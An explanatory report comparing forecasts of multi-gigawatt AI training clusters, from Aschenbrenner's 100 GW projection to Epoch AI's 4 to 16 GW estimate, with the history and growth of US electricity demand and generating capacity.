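# Forecasts of multi-gigawatt AI training clusters and the growth of US electricity supply

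## Power, energy and the flat history of US electricity demand

A training cluster is a group of linked artificial intelligence (AI) chips used for a training run, the computing job that produces an AI model. A cluster can span several sites, but companies have trained the largest models mainly inside single data centers, where physical links let the chips work together on one computation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out in *Build AI in America* (2025) that training needs a great deal of electricity at a few places, whereas the everyday use of finished models can be spread over many smaller sites. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that the cluster behind OpenAI's GPT-4 drew about 10 megawatts in 2022. Extending the rapid growth in clusters' power use, he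 projected a single cluster of 100 gigawatts (100,000 megawatts) by about 2030. No city or factory uses that much electricity, so the natural comparison is with the supply of the whole United States.

Other forecasters expect far less. The research group Epoch AI, for instance, expects the largest training runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. Even clusters of that size would be very large new customers in a country whose electricity use barely grew between about 2005 and 2020.

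### What "one gigawatt" can mean

Power, measured here in gigawatts (GW), is the rate at which a site uses electricity or a plant supplies it. Energy is the amount used or supplied over a period, and yearly totals are usually given in terawatt-hours (TWh). A year has 8,760 hours, so a constant load of 1 GW uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh, in a year. Dividing a yearly total in TWh by 8.76 gives the average power in GW.

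People use the phrase "one-gigawatt data center" for several different quantities. Consider a site whose computing hardware needs 1 GW of electrical capacity. That figure is its IT power, and it is the basis of Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Such a site exists: Epoch AI's largest entry in November 2026, the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, has an estimated 1,037 megawatts of IT power. (The estimates are rough. Epoch AI expects about four in five of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.)

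The hardware turns its electricity into heat, and removing that heat takes more electricity. Some is also lost in the electrical equipment. Facility power includes all of this. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power. Epoch AI assumes a PUE at peak demand of about 1.2 for the big cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other operators. The example site therefore needs 1.2 to 1.4 GW at its peak.

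A data center's operator will request more grid capacity than the site's peak demand. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, defines interconnection capacity as the maximum power that the operator asks the grid to be able to deliver, covering the whole facility plus a design margin. For example, an operator might request 1.5 GW for a site that peaks at 1.2 GW.

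Calculating yearly energy also requires utilization, which is average use divided by maximum capacity. Smith and colleagues put the utilization of interconnection capacity at around 50% across US data centers, though they warn that the evidence for this figure is thin. They attribute the low utilization to spare equipment and maintenance needs. At 50%, the example site would draw 0.75 GW on average and use 6.6 TWh in a year.

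A training site would probably run closer to full capacity than that. Joseph Majkut of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, attributes about 80% of the cost of an AI data center to its chips and only about 5% to power. In *An Energy Strategy for National Renewal* (2025), he argues that owners of very large sites will therefore want to draw close to full capacity around the clock. If the example site held its 1.2 GW peak all year, it would use 10.5 TWh, about 60% more than under the 50% assumption.

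The gap widens when the starting figure is ambiguous. If an announcement of "1 GW" refers to interconnection capacity, and the site uses half of it on average, the yearly total is 4.4 TWh. If it refers to IT power, and the site runs constantly at full load and draws 1.4 times its IT power, the total is 12.3 TWh. The same ambiguity affects national figures. Smith and colleagues project that all US data centers will use 649 TWh in 2030, which is an average draw of 74 GW, or 148 GW of interconnection capacity at 50% utilization.

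Forecasts of AI computing often start from chips instead of watts. They measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same capacity. One H100 draws 700 watts. Including its share of networking, storage and cooling, it needs about 1,400 watts, according to an estimate that Aschenbrenner quotes in *Situational Awareness*. He rounded this to 1,000 watts for his projections because later chips would do somewhat more computing per watt. At that rate, a million H100-equivalents need one gigawatt, though this rule goes out of date as chips improve.

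### The national yardstick

Aschenbrenner compared his 100 GW cluster with total US generation of about 4,250 TWh a year. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that generation averages about 485 GW, and 100 GW is 20.6% of it.

| Constant load | Energy in a year | Share of 4,250 TWh | Something of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 8.76 TWh | 0.2% | One large nuclear reactor; the city of San Diego averages about 0.8 GW |
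| 10 GW | 87.6 TWh | 2.1% | Washington state, which uses about 92 TWh a year |
| 100 GW | 876 TWh | 20.6% | 84% of all sales to US industrial customers in 2025 |

US electricity generation has grown since Aschenbrenner wrote. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, reports 4,309 TWh for 2024 and 4,425 TWh for 2025. The November edition of EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts 4,539 TWh for 2026 and 4,595 TWh for 2027. (The outlook's lower figure for 2026, almost 4,390 TWh, covers only the electric power sector.) The 2026 forecast of 4,539 TWh is equivalent to an average of 518 GW, of which a 100 GW cluster would use 19%, still roughly a fifth.

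The calculation assumes that the cluster runs at full power all year; at 80% utilization, its share of 4,250 TWh falls to 16.5%. It also assumes that the 100 GW is facility power, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner intended, since his 1,000 watts per chip included an allowance for cooling. A cluster with 100 GW of IT power would need 120 to 140 GW at peak, and 25% to 29% of average generation if it stayed at that level. Plants far from a cluster would also have to generate slightly more than the cluster used, because transmission and distribution lines lose energy as heat. These losses are the main reason Americans consumed about 4,200 TWh in 2025, some 5% less than power plants generated.

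A power plant's capacity is the most power it can supply at one moment, and its capacity factor is its actual output as a share of what it would produce at full power all the time. At the end of 2025 the United States had 1,281 GW of utility-scale capacity, according to EIA's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*, and that year's generation averaged 506 GW, so the fleet ran at about 39% of capacity. Nuclear plants, which run almost continuously, made up 7.7% of capacity and supplied 18% of the electricity. Solar plants made up about 12% of capacity and supplied 6.7%.

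Much of the remaining capacity exists to meet demand in a few extreme hours. National demand peaked at 745 GW in 2024, according to Majkut, against an average of about 490 GW. A data center that runs around the clock adds to both average and peak demand, unless its operator agrees to cut back during peak hours.

### Fast growth, a plateau and a return

US electricity demand grew by 9.8% a year from 1949 to 1959, fast enough to double in about seven and a half years, according to EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2012* (2012). Growth slowed in every decade that followed. It still often exceeded 5% a year in the 1960s and 1970s, but ran at 2% to 3% in the 1980s and 1990s and had fallen below 1% by 2013, according to the agency's *U.S. economy and electricity demand growth are linked, but relationship is changing* (2013).

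Percentage growth rates make the early decades look more impressive than they were, because the base was small. In *How unprecedented is power demand growth in the United States?*, the data scientist Hannah Ritchie shows that US electricity generation grew by only about 40 TWh a year in the 1950s and 1960s, and by closer to 100 TWh a year from the 1970s through the 1990s. Absolute growth peaked in the 1970s, when the percentage rate was already falling.

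US electricity demand then flattened, growing by just 0.1% a year between 2005 and 2019, according to EIA's *Fossil generation could rise with faster-than-expected growth in data center power demand* (2026). The agency's *Use of electricity* shows that yearly consumption has fallen only 12 times since 1950, with nine of those declines after 2007.

The return of growth is hard to date. EIA puts growth at 1.7% a year for 2020 to 2025, and the summary of its *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) puts it at 2.1% a year for the last five years. Both periods begin near the low point of the pandemic, so part of the rise is recovery. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, who compiles EIA's data every year and adds the output of rooftop solar panels, finds no growth from 2018 to 2023. His *Our latest summary and graphs about US energy, electricity, and GDP* reports growth of 2.1% in 2024 and 2.4% in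 2025. He sees nothing "explosive" in the national numbers and cautions that two years are too few to establish a trend. He finds much faster growth, though, in the Texas grid run by ERCOT and in the PJM grid, which covers Washington, DC, and all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois.

A third year of data now shows the same trend, although weather adds some noise. In January EIA (2026) expected electricity use to rise by 1% in 2026 and 3% in 2027, which it described as the strongest four-year growth since 2000. EIA's July forecasts, reported in Reuters' *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026), implied growth of 1.8% and 3.0%. By October it had raised its 2026 forecast to 2.2% and cut its 2027 forecast to 1.6%, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026).

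The hot summer of 2026 explains part of the increase. EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) shows that generation in August was 6.8% higher than in August 2025. The EIA outlook assumes a milder summer in 2027 and therefore lower use in homes. The sector figures are a better guide to the underlying change. Enerdata reports that commercial customers, a group that includes data centers, used 2.9% more electricity in 2025, and that the October forecast has them using 3.7% more in 2026 and 2.8% more in 2027. Industrial use rose only 0.7% in 2025 but is forecast to rise 2.7% in 2027.

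EIA projects that US electricity demand will grow 0.9% to 1.6% a year through 2050, with data center servers as a major factor. A 100 GW cluster would add 876 TWh to the 2026 total by 2030, or 219 TWh a year. That would require about 4.5% annual growth even if no other customer used more. Demand grew by 116 TWh in 2025. A 10 GW cluster would add 22 TWh a year from 2026 to 2030, less than a fifth of the 2025 increase.

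### Why demand stayed flat while the economy grew

Until 1973, electricity use grew faster than gross domestic product (GDP) because homes and firms were switching to electric equipment. The two then grew at almost the same rate until the mid-1990s. After that, Koomey writes, they appeared to "decouple" as GDP kept rising and electricity use lagged further behind.

In *After more than a decade of little change* (2025), EIA explains that population and economic growth pushed demand up during the flat years, but more efficient equipment and a shift from manufacturing to services offset the increase. A new refrigerator in 2013, for example, used less than a third as much electricity as one from the late 1970s, EIA found, even though refrigerators had grown larger. Federal standards also made lighting and other appliances more efficient, and more of the old stock wore out each year. By then most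 households also owned the major appliances they wanted, so fewer purchases added a new use of electricity.

The same happened in offices and shops. Electricity use per square foot of commercial floor space reached a record 14.9 kilowatt-hours in 2003, and EIA does not expect it to pass that level until 2031 or 2032. The economy's shift from factories to service businesses, which tend to use less energy, also helped keep demand flat.

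Rooftop solar panels generate too little electricity to have hidden much growth in demand, although official sales figures leave out what households make and use themselves. EIA estimates that small solar systems generated about 93 TWh in 2025, or 2% of what utility-scale plants produced. Koomey's series stays flat from 2018 to 2023 even with rooftop output included.

In 2013 these forces seemed likely to last. EIA did not expect demand to rebound sharply unless a new electricity-using device spread very rapidly, and it suggested that electric vehicles might. The forecast held for about a decade, after which demand rebounded, more because of data centers than electric vehicles.

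### What the flat years did to the power industry

A utility with flat sales replaces old plants but has little reason to build for growth. The industry replaced many coal plants with gas, wind and solar. Majkut writes that these replacements did not add to the country's ability to serve large loads that run nearly all the time, and that the power system entered the AI boom with thin reserves at peak demand. Anthropic similarly says that after two decades of growth below 1% a year, the energy system was no longer used to expanding quickly.

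When Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024, utilities had recently raised their forecast of cumulative demand growth over the next five years from 2.6% to 4.7%. Majkut notes that Georgia Power, Georgia's main utility, projected 6.6 GW of new load by 2030–2031 in an updated plan, about 17 times what it had anticipated in its 2022 plan. Data centers do not account for the whole revision, which also reflected new factories in the state for solar equipment and electric vehicles.

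Equipment makers were also unprepared. Majkut reports that gas turbine manufacturers had sold their output through 2028 or 2029 and that turbine prices had doubled. According to Anthropic, US producers can take about three years to deliver transformers and circuit breakers, which every new plant and data center needs. Flat demand is a plausible cause of these delays, because manufacturers had no reason to keep factories ready for orders that had not come for 15 years. The sudden boom, tariffs and slow permits would have caused problems anyway, and neither source estimates how much each factor contributed.

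The US grid has spare capacity at most hours, when many plants stand idle. EIA tested a case in which demand through 2027 grew 50% faster than its forecast in the regions with the most data center construction, with no extra power plants. Most regions could meet the extra demand, mainly by running existing gas and coal plants more. Texas was the exception, with average wholesale prices 79% higher in 2027 than in the base forecast. At least for growth of a few percent a year, capacity is therefore short mainly at peak hours and in particular places.

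### The record for new power plants

US developers added a record 58 GW of generating capacity in 2002. Gas plants made up 57 GW of it, according to EIA data reported by Modern Power Systems (2025). The most added in any year since was 53 GW in 2025, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). China added over 400 GW in 2024, by Anthropic's count.

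Developers planned to add 86 GW of capacity in 2026, which would easily break the record, but such plans tend to slip. In August 2025, developers still expected to finish 64 GW that year, and they completed 83% of it. The 2026 plans included 43.4 GW of solar, but EIA's November outlook forecasts an increase of only 31 GW, from 152 GW to 183 GW. Batteries are closer to schedule, with 8.3 GW added in the first half of 2026 and another 14 GW planned for the second (EIA, 2026), for a total of 22.3 GW against the 24 GW originally planned. Even with the solar shortfall, 2026 could set a record.

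However, a gigawatt of capacity added in 2026 will, on average, be able to supply less energy than one added in 2002. Gas plants can run at any hour, but gas accounts for only 6.3 GW of the 2026 plans, while solar and batteries together account for more than three-quarters. US solar plants ran at roughly a quarter of their capacity in 2025, so the full 43.4 GW of planned solar would supply an average of about 11 GW. Batteries only shift energy from one hour to another, with some loss. To serve a 100 GW cluster with gas plants alone, developers would have to build almost twice the capacity added in 2002 and run every plant without a break.

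## The case for a 100-gigawatt training cluster by 2030

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner estimated how large the biggest training clusters would be by 2030 if training compute kept growing at its recent rate. Training compute is the total calculation used to train a model. *Situational Awareness* presents his estimates in a table, which he describes as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Each row describes one cluster and gives the power it draws at full load.

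| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | Aschenbrenner's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | About $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 average homes |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW | The Hoover Dam or a large nuclear reactor |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW | A small or medium US state |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW | More than 20% of US electricity production |

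### From GPT-4 to 100 gigawatts

Aschenbrenner's calculation begins with the cluster that trained GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022. Outside analysts estimated that OpenAI used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips. One H100, the next generation, does the work of two or three A100s, so he counts the cluster as 10,000 H100-equivalents.

He then assumes growth of half an order of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so half of one is the square root of ten, or about 3.2, and two years of growth multiply the cluster by ten. Eight years multiply it by 10,000, which gives 100 million H100-equivalents in 2030. At 1 kilowatt each, the power column follows a single formula:

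Power in year *t* = 10 MW × 10^(0.5 × (*t* − 2022))

Small errors in the growth rate have large effects because growth compounds. The 2030 cluster would need 16 GW at a growth rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, but about 630 GW at 0.6, which is more than all US power plants generate on average.

Training compute can also grow faster than clusters do, because a company can get more computing out of the same chips by training for longer or keeping the chips busier. Aschenbrenner attributes all the growth to bigger clusters, so his forecast would overstate their size if training runs got longer.

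The forecast also assumes a constant 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, which accounts for much of the gap between it and lower forecasts. Aschenbrenner expected only modest gains in efficiency because much of the recent improvement had come from specializing chips for AI. For example, designers had made chips calculate with shorter, less precise numbers, and they can shorten the numbers only so far. Cooling, networking and storage already used about half the power, and he expected those needs to remain.

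He added that if efficiency did improve sharply, companies would probably use the same power and get more computing from it. That is plausible, but it changes the argument. The table uses the compute trend to work out how much power a cluster needs. If companies instead buy all the power they can and treat better chips as a bonus, the 100 GW figure would have to be explained by budgets and electricity supply rather than by the compute trend.

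The figures in the cost column, unlike those in the power column, account for steady improvement in hardware. Aschenbrenner prices the GPT-4 cluster at 10,000 H100-equivalents for $25,000 each, then doubles the total to $500 million to cover everything besides the chips. The more familiar figure of $100 million for GPT-4 covers only the rent of the chips during training. Ten thousand times as much computing would cost $5 trillion at the same prices. He reduces this to about $1 trillion by assuming that a dollar buys about 35% more computing each year.

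The two columns imply that cluster costs fall from $50 per watt in 2022 to about $10 per watt in 2030. Announced projects cost much more per watt. In September 2025, Stargate, OpenAI's data center program with Oracle and SoftBank, had planned sites totaling nearly 7 GW and more than $400 billion, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025). At that price, about $57 per watt, $1 trillion would buy less than 18 GW. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extends past trends and forecasts a smaller leading system in 2030, which would need 9 GW and cost $200 billion, or about $22 per watt. At that price, $1 trillion would buy 45 GW.

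The planned Georgia site described in *OpenAI is spending $30 billion on a new mega 3.2 GW data center* (Collins, 2026) works out at about $9 per watt, which is closer to Aschenbrenner's price, but that figure may well leave out the chips. If chips make up about 80% of the cost of an AI data center, as Majkut estimates, a $57-per-watt site would cost about $11 per watt without them. Aschenbrenner's "$1T+" leaves room for a higher price, but 100 GW would probably cost several trillion dollars.

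He had some evidence for the early rows. Amazon had bought a 1 GW data center campus next to a nuclear plant, and there were rumors of a 1 GW cluster in Kuwait with 1.4 million H100-equivalents, which would need only about 0.7 kilowatts each. At least one campus of about 1 GW now operates, so his figure for 2026 was reasonable. For 2028 he could cite only media reports that Microsoft and OpenAI were considering a $100 billion cluster. He offered no example for 2030 and suggested that a cluster of that size might take a "national consortium". He also acknowledged that the power would be much easier to find if companies could spread a training run over 100 locations.

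### All the world's AI chips

A second table in *Situational Awareness* covers total AI investment, which Aschenbrenner expected to roughly double each year while the largest cluster tripled. The last column converts his percentages to average power, using his figure of 4,250 TWh for annual US electricity production.

| Year | Investment in the year | H100-equivalents shipped | Power as a share of US electricity production | Average power |
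|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $150 billion | 5–10 million | 1–2% | 5–10 GW |
| 2026 | About $500 billion | Tens of millions | 5% | 24 GW |
| 2028 | About $2 trillion | About 100 million | 20% | 97 GW |
| 2030 | About $8 trillion | Many hundreds of millions | 100% | 485 GW |

The table covers the whole world, and Aschenbrenner uses US electricity production only for comparison. He notes that some of the chips would be in other countries, so the last row is not a forecast that AI will consume all American electricity.

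The power figures also seem to cover only the chips shipped in each year. For 2028, 100 million H100-equivalents at 1 kilowatt each need 100 GW, which already accounts for the 20% in the table. If every chip shipped since 2024 were still running, the 2028 total would nearly double.

The two tables imply that the largest cluster takes a growing share of the world's chips: 1–2% of a year's shipments in 2024, 10% in 2028 and about 20% in 2030. Aschenbrenner expected some concentration because he thought a few leading laboratories would get well ahead of the rest. He also expected a strong majority of AI chips to run finished models for users. Meta already used most of its 350,000 H100s that way and had only about 45,000 in its largest training clusters. If most chips served users, the remainder would be enough for only a few 100 GW clusters.

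He thought chip supply would be a smaller obstacle than power. He estimated that a year of leading-edge production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, would be enough for the 2030 cluster. Most of that production went into devices such as smartphones, which sit idle for much of the day and use little power, whereas AI chips run almost continuously. Moving production from phones to AI would therefore raise electricity demand long before the factories ran out of capacity. To supply the whole industry in 2030, though, TSMC would need about four times its 2024 capacity.

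### The gas argument

Aschenbrenner called power "probably the single biggest constraint" on supply. The grid had little spare capacity, existing customers held long-term contracts, and a large nuclear plant took a decade to build. He wondered when technology companies would start buying aluminum producers for their electricity contracts, since one smelter can draw 930 MW.

He proposed using natural gas. The Marcellus and Utica shale formations around Pennsylvania were producing about 36 billion cubic feet a day. By his figures, that could generate just under 150 GW continuously with simple generators, or 250 GW with combined-cycle plants, which also use the waste heat from a gas turbine to make electricity. He estimated that a 100 GW cluster would need about 1,200 new wells, each producing 10 million cubic feet a day. One rig can drill about three wells a month, so 40 rigs could drill them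 all in ten months. The Marcellus had about 40 rigs in 2024 and about 80 as recently as 2019.

The estimate of 1,200 wells is too low on its own assumptions. Those wells would produce 12 billion cubic feet of gas a day, but a 100 GW cluster would burn about 14 billion with combined-cycle plants and about 24 billion with simple generators. The cluster would therefore need 1,400 to 2,400 wells, which 40 rigs would take 12 to 20 months to drill.

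A footnote on replacing depleted wells contains a larger error. Aschenbrenner assumes that each well yields 20 billion cubic feet over its lifetime and concludes that two new wells a month would keep production steady. But 12 billion cubic feet a day is about 365 billion a month, the lifetime output of 18 wells. Maintaining production would therefore take six rigs rather than the one he estimates. That is still few for a region that recently had 80, and the corrected figures still support his view that the country has enough gas.

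He expected building the power plants to be harder than drilling the wells. At just under $1,000 per kilowatt, 100 GW of gas plants would cost about $100 billion, and he thought companies could build combined-cycle plants in about two years. This estimate excludes spare plants to cover maintenance or breakdowns. But even at twice the price, the plants would cost a fifth as much as a trillion-dollar cluster, so money is unlikely to be the obstacle. Delivery times are a more serious problem, since turbine makers have sold their output years ahead.

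Aschenbrenner called the remaining barriers "entirely self-made". He blamed government and tech company climate commitments, slow permits and environmental reviews. He said he would prefer clean energy but worried that delays would push the clusters to Middle Eastern autocracies, whose governments could steal the models or seize the hardware. Companies have since turned to gas on a large scale. Meta, for example, ordered ten gas plants for its planned 7.5 GW Hyperion project in Louisiana, as Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026).

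### Who would pay

Aschenbrenner argues that AI revenue pays for each tenfold step. The GPT-4 cluster cost perhaps $500 million, and OpenAI and Microsoft were soon earning billions of dollars a year from AI. OpenAI's annualized revenue doubled from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. If it kept doubling every six months, it would reach about $10 billion by early 2025 and $100 billion in the second half of 2026.

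Aschenbrenner thought a large technology company could plausibly earn $100 billion a year from AI by about 2026. Microsoft Office had about 350 million paying subscribers, and if a third of them paid $100 a month for an AI add-on, Microsoft would take in $140 billion a year. With that much revenue, he expected the largest companies to each invest hundreds of billions of dollars, roughly the price of the 2028 cluster.

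He based his case for the 2030 cluster on AI that could do much of the work of office employees, who earn tens of trillions of dollars a year worldwide. He added that governments might pay for the cluster for national security reasons.

Aschenbrenner thought that a cluster costing $100 billion or less would probably be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most intellectual work. He suggested that the trillion-dollar cluster could be used to develop and run superintelligence, or to reach AGI if that turned out to be harder than expected. If AGI comes early, its earnings could plausibly pay for the larger cluster. This part of the argument is weaker if AGI comes late, because companies would need the larger cluster before they had the product that was supposed to pay for it, and would have to rely on patient investors or government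 money.

Aschenbrenner also compared the investment he expected by 2027, $1 trillion a year or about 3% of US GDP, with historical precedents. The Manhattan and Apollo programs reached only 0.4% of GDP in their peak years, but private investment in British railways in the 1840s totaled about 40% of British GDP over a decade, or roughly 4% a year. These comparisons make $1 trillion a year look possible. The $8 trillion in his table for 2030 would be about 29% of US GDP, although investors in other countries would provide part of it. His only precedents on that scale are wartime borrowing and fast-growing economies such as China, which has spent more than 40% of GDP on investment of all kinds.

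OpenAI raised its projected spending on compute by 2030 from $600 billion to $750 billion, according to Hess (2026) in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. Even the whole amount would not pay for a single trillion-dollar cluster.

### Power in the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a possible path to superintelligence by the end of 2027, led by a fictional US company called OpenBrain. In late 2025, OpenBrain has a cluster of 2.5 million H100-equivalents that has cost $100 billion and draws 2 GW. Fiber-optic cables connect the cluster's campuses across the country, letting them work almost as if they were next door to each other. The scenario therefore assumes distributed training, a possibility Aschenbrenner left open.

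By the end of 2026, AI 2027 has OpenBrain drawing 6 GW at peak, all AI in the United States 33 GW and all AI worldwide 38 GW. A supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, projects about 10 GW for the leading company in December 2027, 50 GW for the country and 60 GW for the world. (The two do not match exactly. The supplement's own table has 29 GW worldwide in 2026.)

Dean bases his forecast on the supply of chips, whereas Aschenbrenner based his on the growth of training runs. Dean expects the world's stock of AI computing to grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. This assumes that chip efficiency grows 1.35-fold a year and chip production 1.65-fold, with production limited mainly by advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory.

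Dean expects power use to grow more slowly than computing because the electricity needed per H100-equivalent falls from 1.3 kilowatts in 2023 to 1 kilowatt in 2024 and 550 watts in 2027. The 2027 figure is based on Nvidia's Rubin chips, which he expects to do six times the work of an H100 for about 3.3 times the power. If Aschenbrenner's 2030 cluster used equally efficient chips, its 100 million H100-equivalents would need 55 GW.

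The scenario's national percentages look small because they compare AI's power demand with the capacity of US power plants. Dean gives 50 GW as around 3.5% of a projected 1,350 GW of capacity. Average generation is a fairer comparison for a nearly constant load, and 50 GW is about 10% of that.

Dean's figure of 10 GW for the leading company at the end of 2027 covers all of its computing, while Aschenbrenner's 10 GW for 2028 is for one cluster. Dean assigns only 20% of the company's computing to training runs by late 2027. The rest goes mostly to research experiments, synthetic training data and serving customers. By his figures, the last training run of 2027 uses about 2.9 million H100-equivalents, or 1.6 GW. Aschenbrenner also expected a cluster to handle experiments and failed runs, so the two forecasts differ by somewhat less than the gap between 1.6 and 10 GW.

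The 2027 numbers also depend on very fast progress in AI. AI 2027 describes its forecasts as much better grounded through 2026 than afterward. When they published, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

### What the laboratories have asked for and announced

In 2024, within months of Aschenbrenner's essay, OpenAI gave US officials a document on the benefits of building 5 GW data centers in various states. Joe Dominguez, chief executive of the power company Constellation Energy, said he had heard that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted five to seven of them, a total of 25–35 GW.

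*OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that by 2026 OpenAI had agreed to lease a planned 10 GW campus. No other announced site comes as close to the later rows of Aschenbrenner's table, but the campus would have only a tenth of the power capacity of his 2030 cluster. A lease also does not commit OpenAI to using the whole campus for one training run.

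Most of OpenAI's other targets cover the whole company. In January 2025 it committed to securing 10 GW in the United States by 2029, and in April 2026 it announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had already passed that mark. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) explains that "secured" here means the company has signed contracts. OpenAI had only 1.9 GW available in 2025, up from 0.2 GW in 2023 and 0.6 GW in 2024, according to an investor memo described in Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*.

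The same memo set a target of 30 GW by 2030. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Targets 30GW AI Compute Buildout by 2030* (2026) reports that OpenAI also published this target in a graphic. The company's capacity tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, almost exactly the growth rate that Aschenbrenner assumed for clusters. Reaching 30 GW in 2030 requires growth of only about 1.7-fold a year, so OpenAI is planning for much slower growth than his trend. Its 2030 total, spread over many sites and uses, would be less than a third of his single 100 GW cluster.

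The slowdown may come late in the decade. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for its company total in 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. It also cites outside estimates that put the company totals for OpenAI and Anthropic at 5–6 GW each at the end of 2026.

Altman reportedly told employees that he was aiming for a much larger number, 250 GW by 2033. *Altman's AI Power Grab Is Tone Deaf and Infeasible* (Denning, 2025) compares this to a third of peak demand on the whole US grid. OpenAI's goal of adding 1 GW a week, reported in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Add 1 Gigawatt of Compute Per Week*, would mean adding 52 GW a year, about as much as the capacity of all the power plants and batteries that US developers added in 2025. OpenAI has signed contracts for only a small part of what these goals would require.

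In July 2025, Anthropic expected to use a 2 GW data center for a single training run in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028, half of Aschenbrenner's figure for that year. It estimated that frontier training would take 20–25 GW in total, split across several locations, because a handful of US companies would need similar capacity. Many experts expected running finished models to need at least as much again, which would bring the US total to at least 40–50 GW.

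Anthropic estimated that the whole US AI sector would need at least 50 GW of capacity by 2028. It based this partly on a RAND Corporation projection that AI could need 117 GW worldwide in 2028, and on the US share of data center power, which is almost half. Dean reached the same 50 GW one year earlier, and Aschenbrenner's worldwide figure for 2028, 97 GW, is close to RAND's. The forecasts for AI as a whole agree fairly well, while those for a single training run in 2027 or 2028 range from 1.6 to 10 GW. All these forecasts extend the same recent boom in AI chips, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasts would be. Anthropic also published its estimate in a report urging the government to speed up permits and grid connections, so it had a reason to emphasize high demand.

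## The case for training runs of 4 to 16 gigawatts

Aschenbrenner assumed that a given amount of computing would always need the same power, and that companies would meet all the growth in training compute with bigger clusters. Epoch AI dropped both assumptions in a forecast it prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US nonprofit research body. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (August 2025) projects that the largest training run of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW, and that all US AI data centers could need more than 50 GW by then, up from about 5 GW in 2025.

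The range of 4 to 16 GW refers to peak facility power. Running at its peak all year, a 4 GW cluster would use less than 1% of the electricity that EIA expects the US to generate in 2026, and a 16 GW cluster would use about 3%.

### Turning compute growth into power growth

By Epoch AI's count, the compute used to train the largest models has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, while the power needed to train them has grown only 2.2-fold. Newer chips do more computing per watt, and companies have let training runs last longer. A run that takes twice as long needs half as many chips to do the same total amount of computing, and so half the power. The forecast combines these trends in one formula:

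Growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in energy efficiency × growth in run length)

Each term is a yearly multiple. Epoch AI first tries the formula on rounded historical values, with compute growing 4-fold a year, chips becoming 40% more efficient and runs becoming 26% longer:

4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.26) = 2.27

That rate is close to the 2.2-fold growth Epoch AI estimates from the hardware used to train known models. The two differ somewhat because they are based on different sets of models and chips.

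Individual models show the same growth. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster that drew about 22 MW. (Aschenbrenner's figure of 10 MW is lower because he converted the cluster's older chips to an equivalent number of H100s, which are more efficient.) About two years later xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, trained Grok 3 on at least 100,000 H100s at its Colossus site in Memphis, which then had a peak demand of around 150 MW, about 5% of the local utility's peak.

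To project the trend to 2030, Epoch AI keeps compute growth at 4.2-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.6 to 4.9, and reconsiders the other two rates.

Estimates of past efficiency growth depend on which chips are included. Computing per watt improved by 26% a year across 47 graphics chips from 2010 to 2023, and by 40% a year across nine widely used AI chips since 2019, though the second estimate has wide error margins because the sample is so small. Nvidia's B200 is 62% more efficient than the H100, which came out two years earlier. That works out at 27% a year, but it doesn't establish which estimate is right. Epoch AI averages the two rates to get 33%, which it uses as its low value. Its high value also allows for a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers in training, which could double efficiency. Spread over five years, that doubling raises the yearly rate to 52%.

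The forecast departs most from history in its assumption about run length. Training runs for the largest models had been getting about 50% longer each year, and many now take around 100 days. At that pace, a 100-day run would grow to more than two years by 2030. Epoch AI's researchers had earlier found that no run should last longer than 14 or 15 months, because a rival could start later with better chips and methods, finish at the same time and have the better model. Competition probably sets a tighter limit, since companies were releasing new models every few months. Epoch AI therefore assumes that runs will lengthen by only 10% to 20% a year, reaching between 160 and 250 days in 2030.

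It combines the three rates in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from each range. The median result is 2.6-fold annual growth in power, and 80% of the results fall between 2.2-fold and 2.9-fold.

### What separates 4 gigawatts from 16

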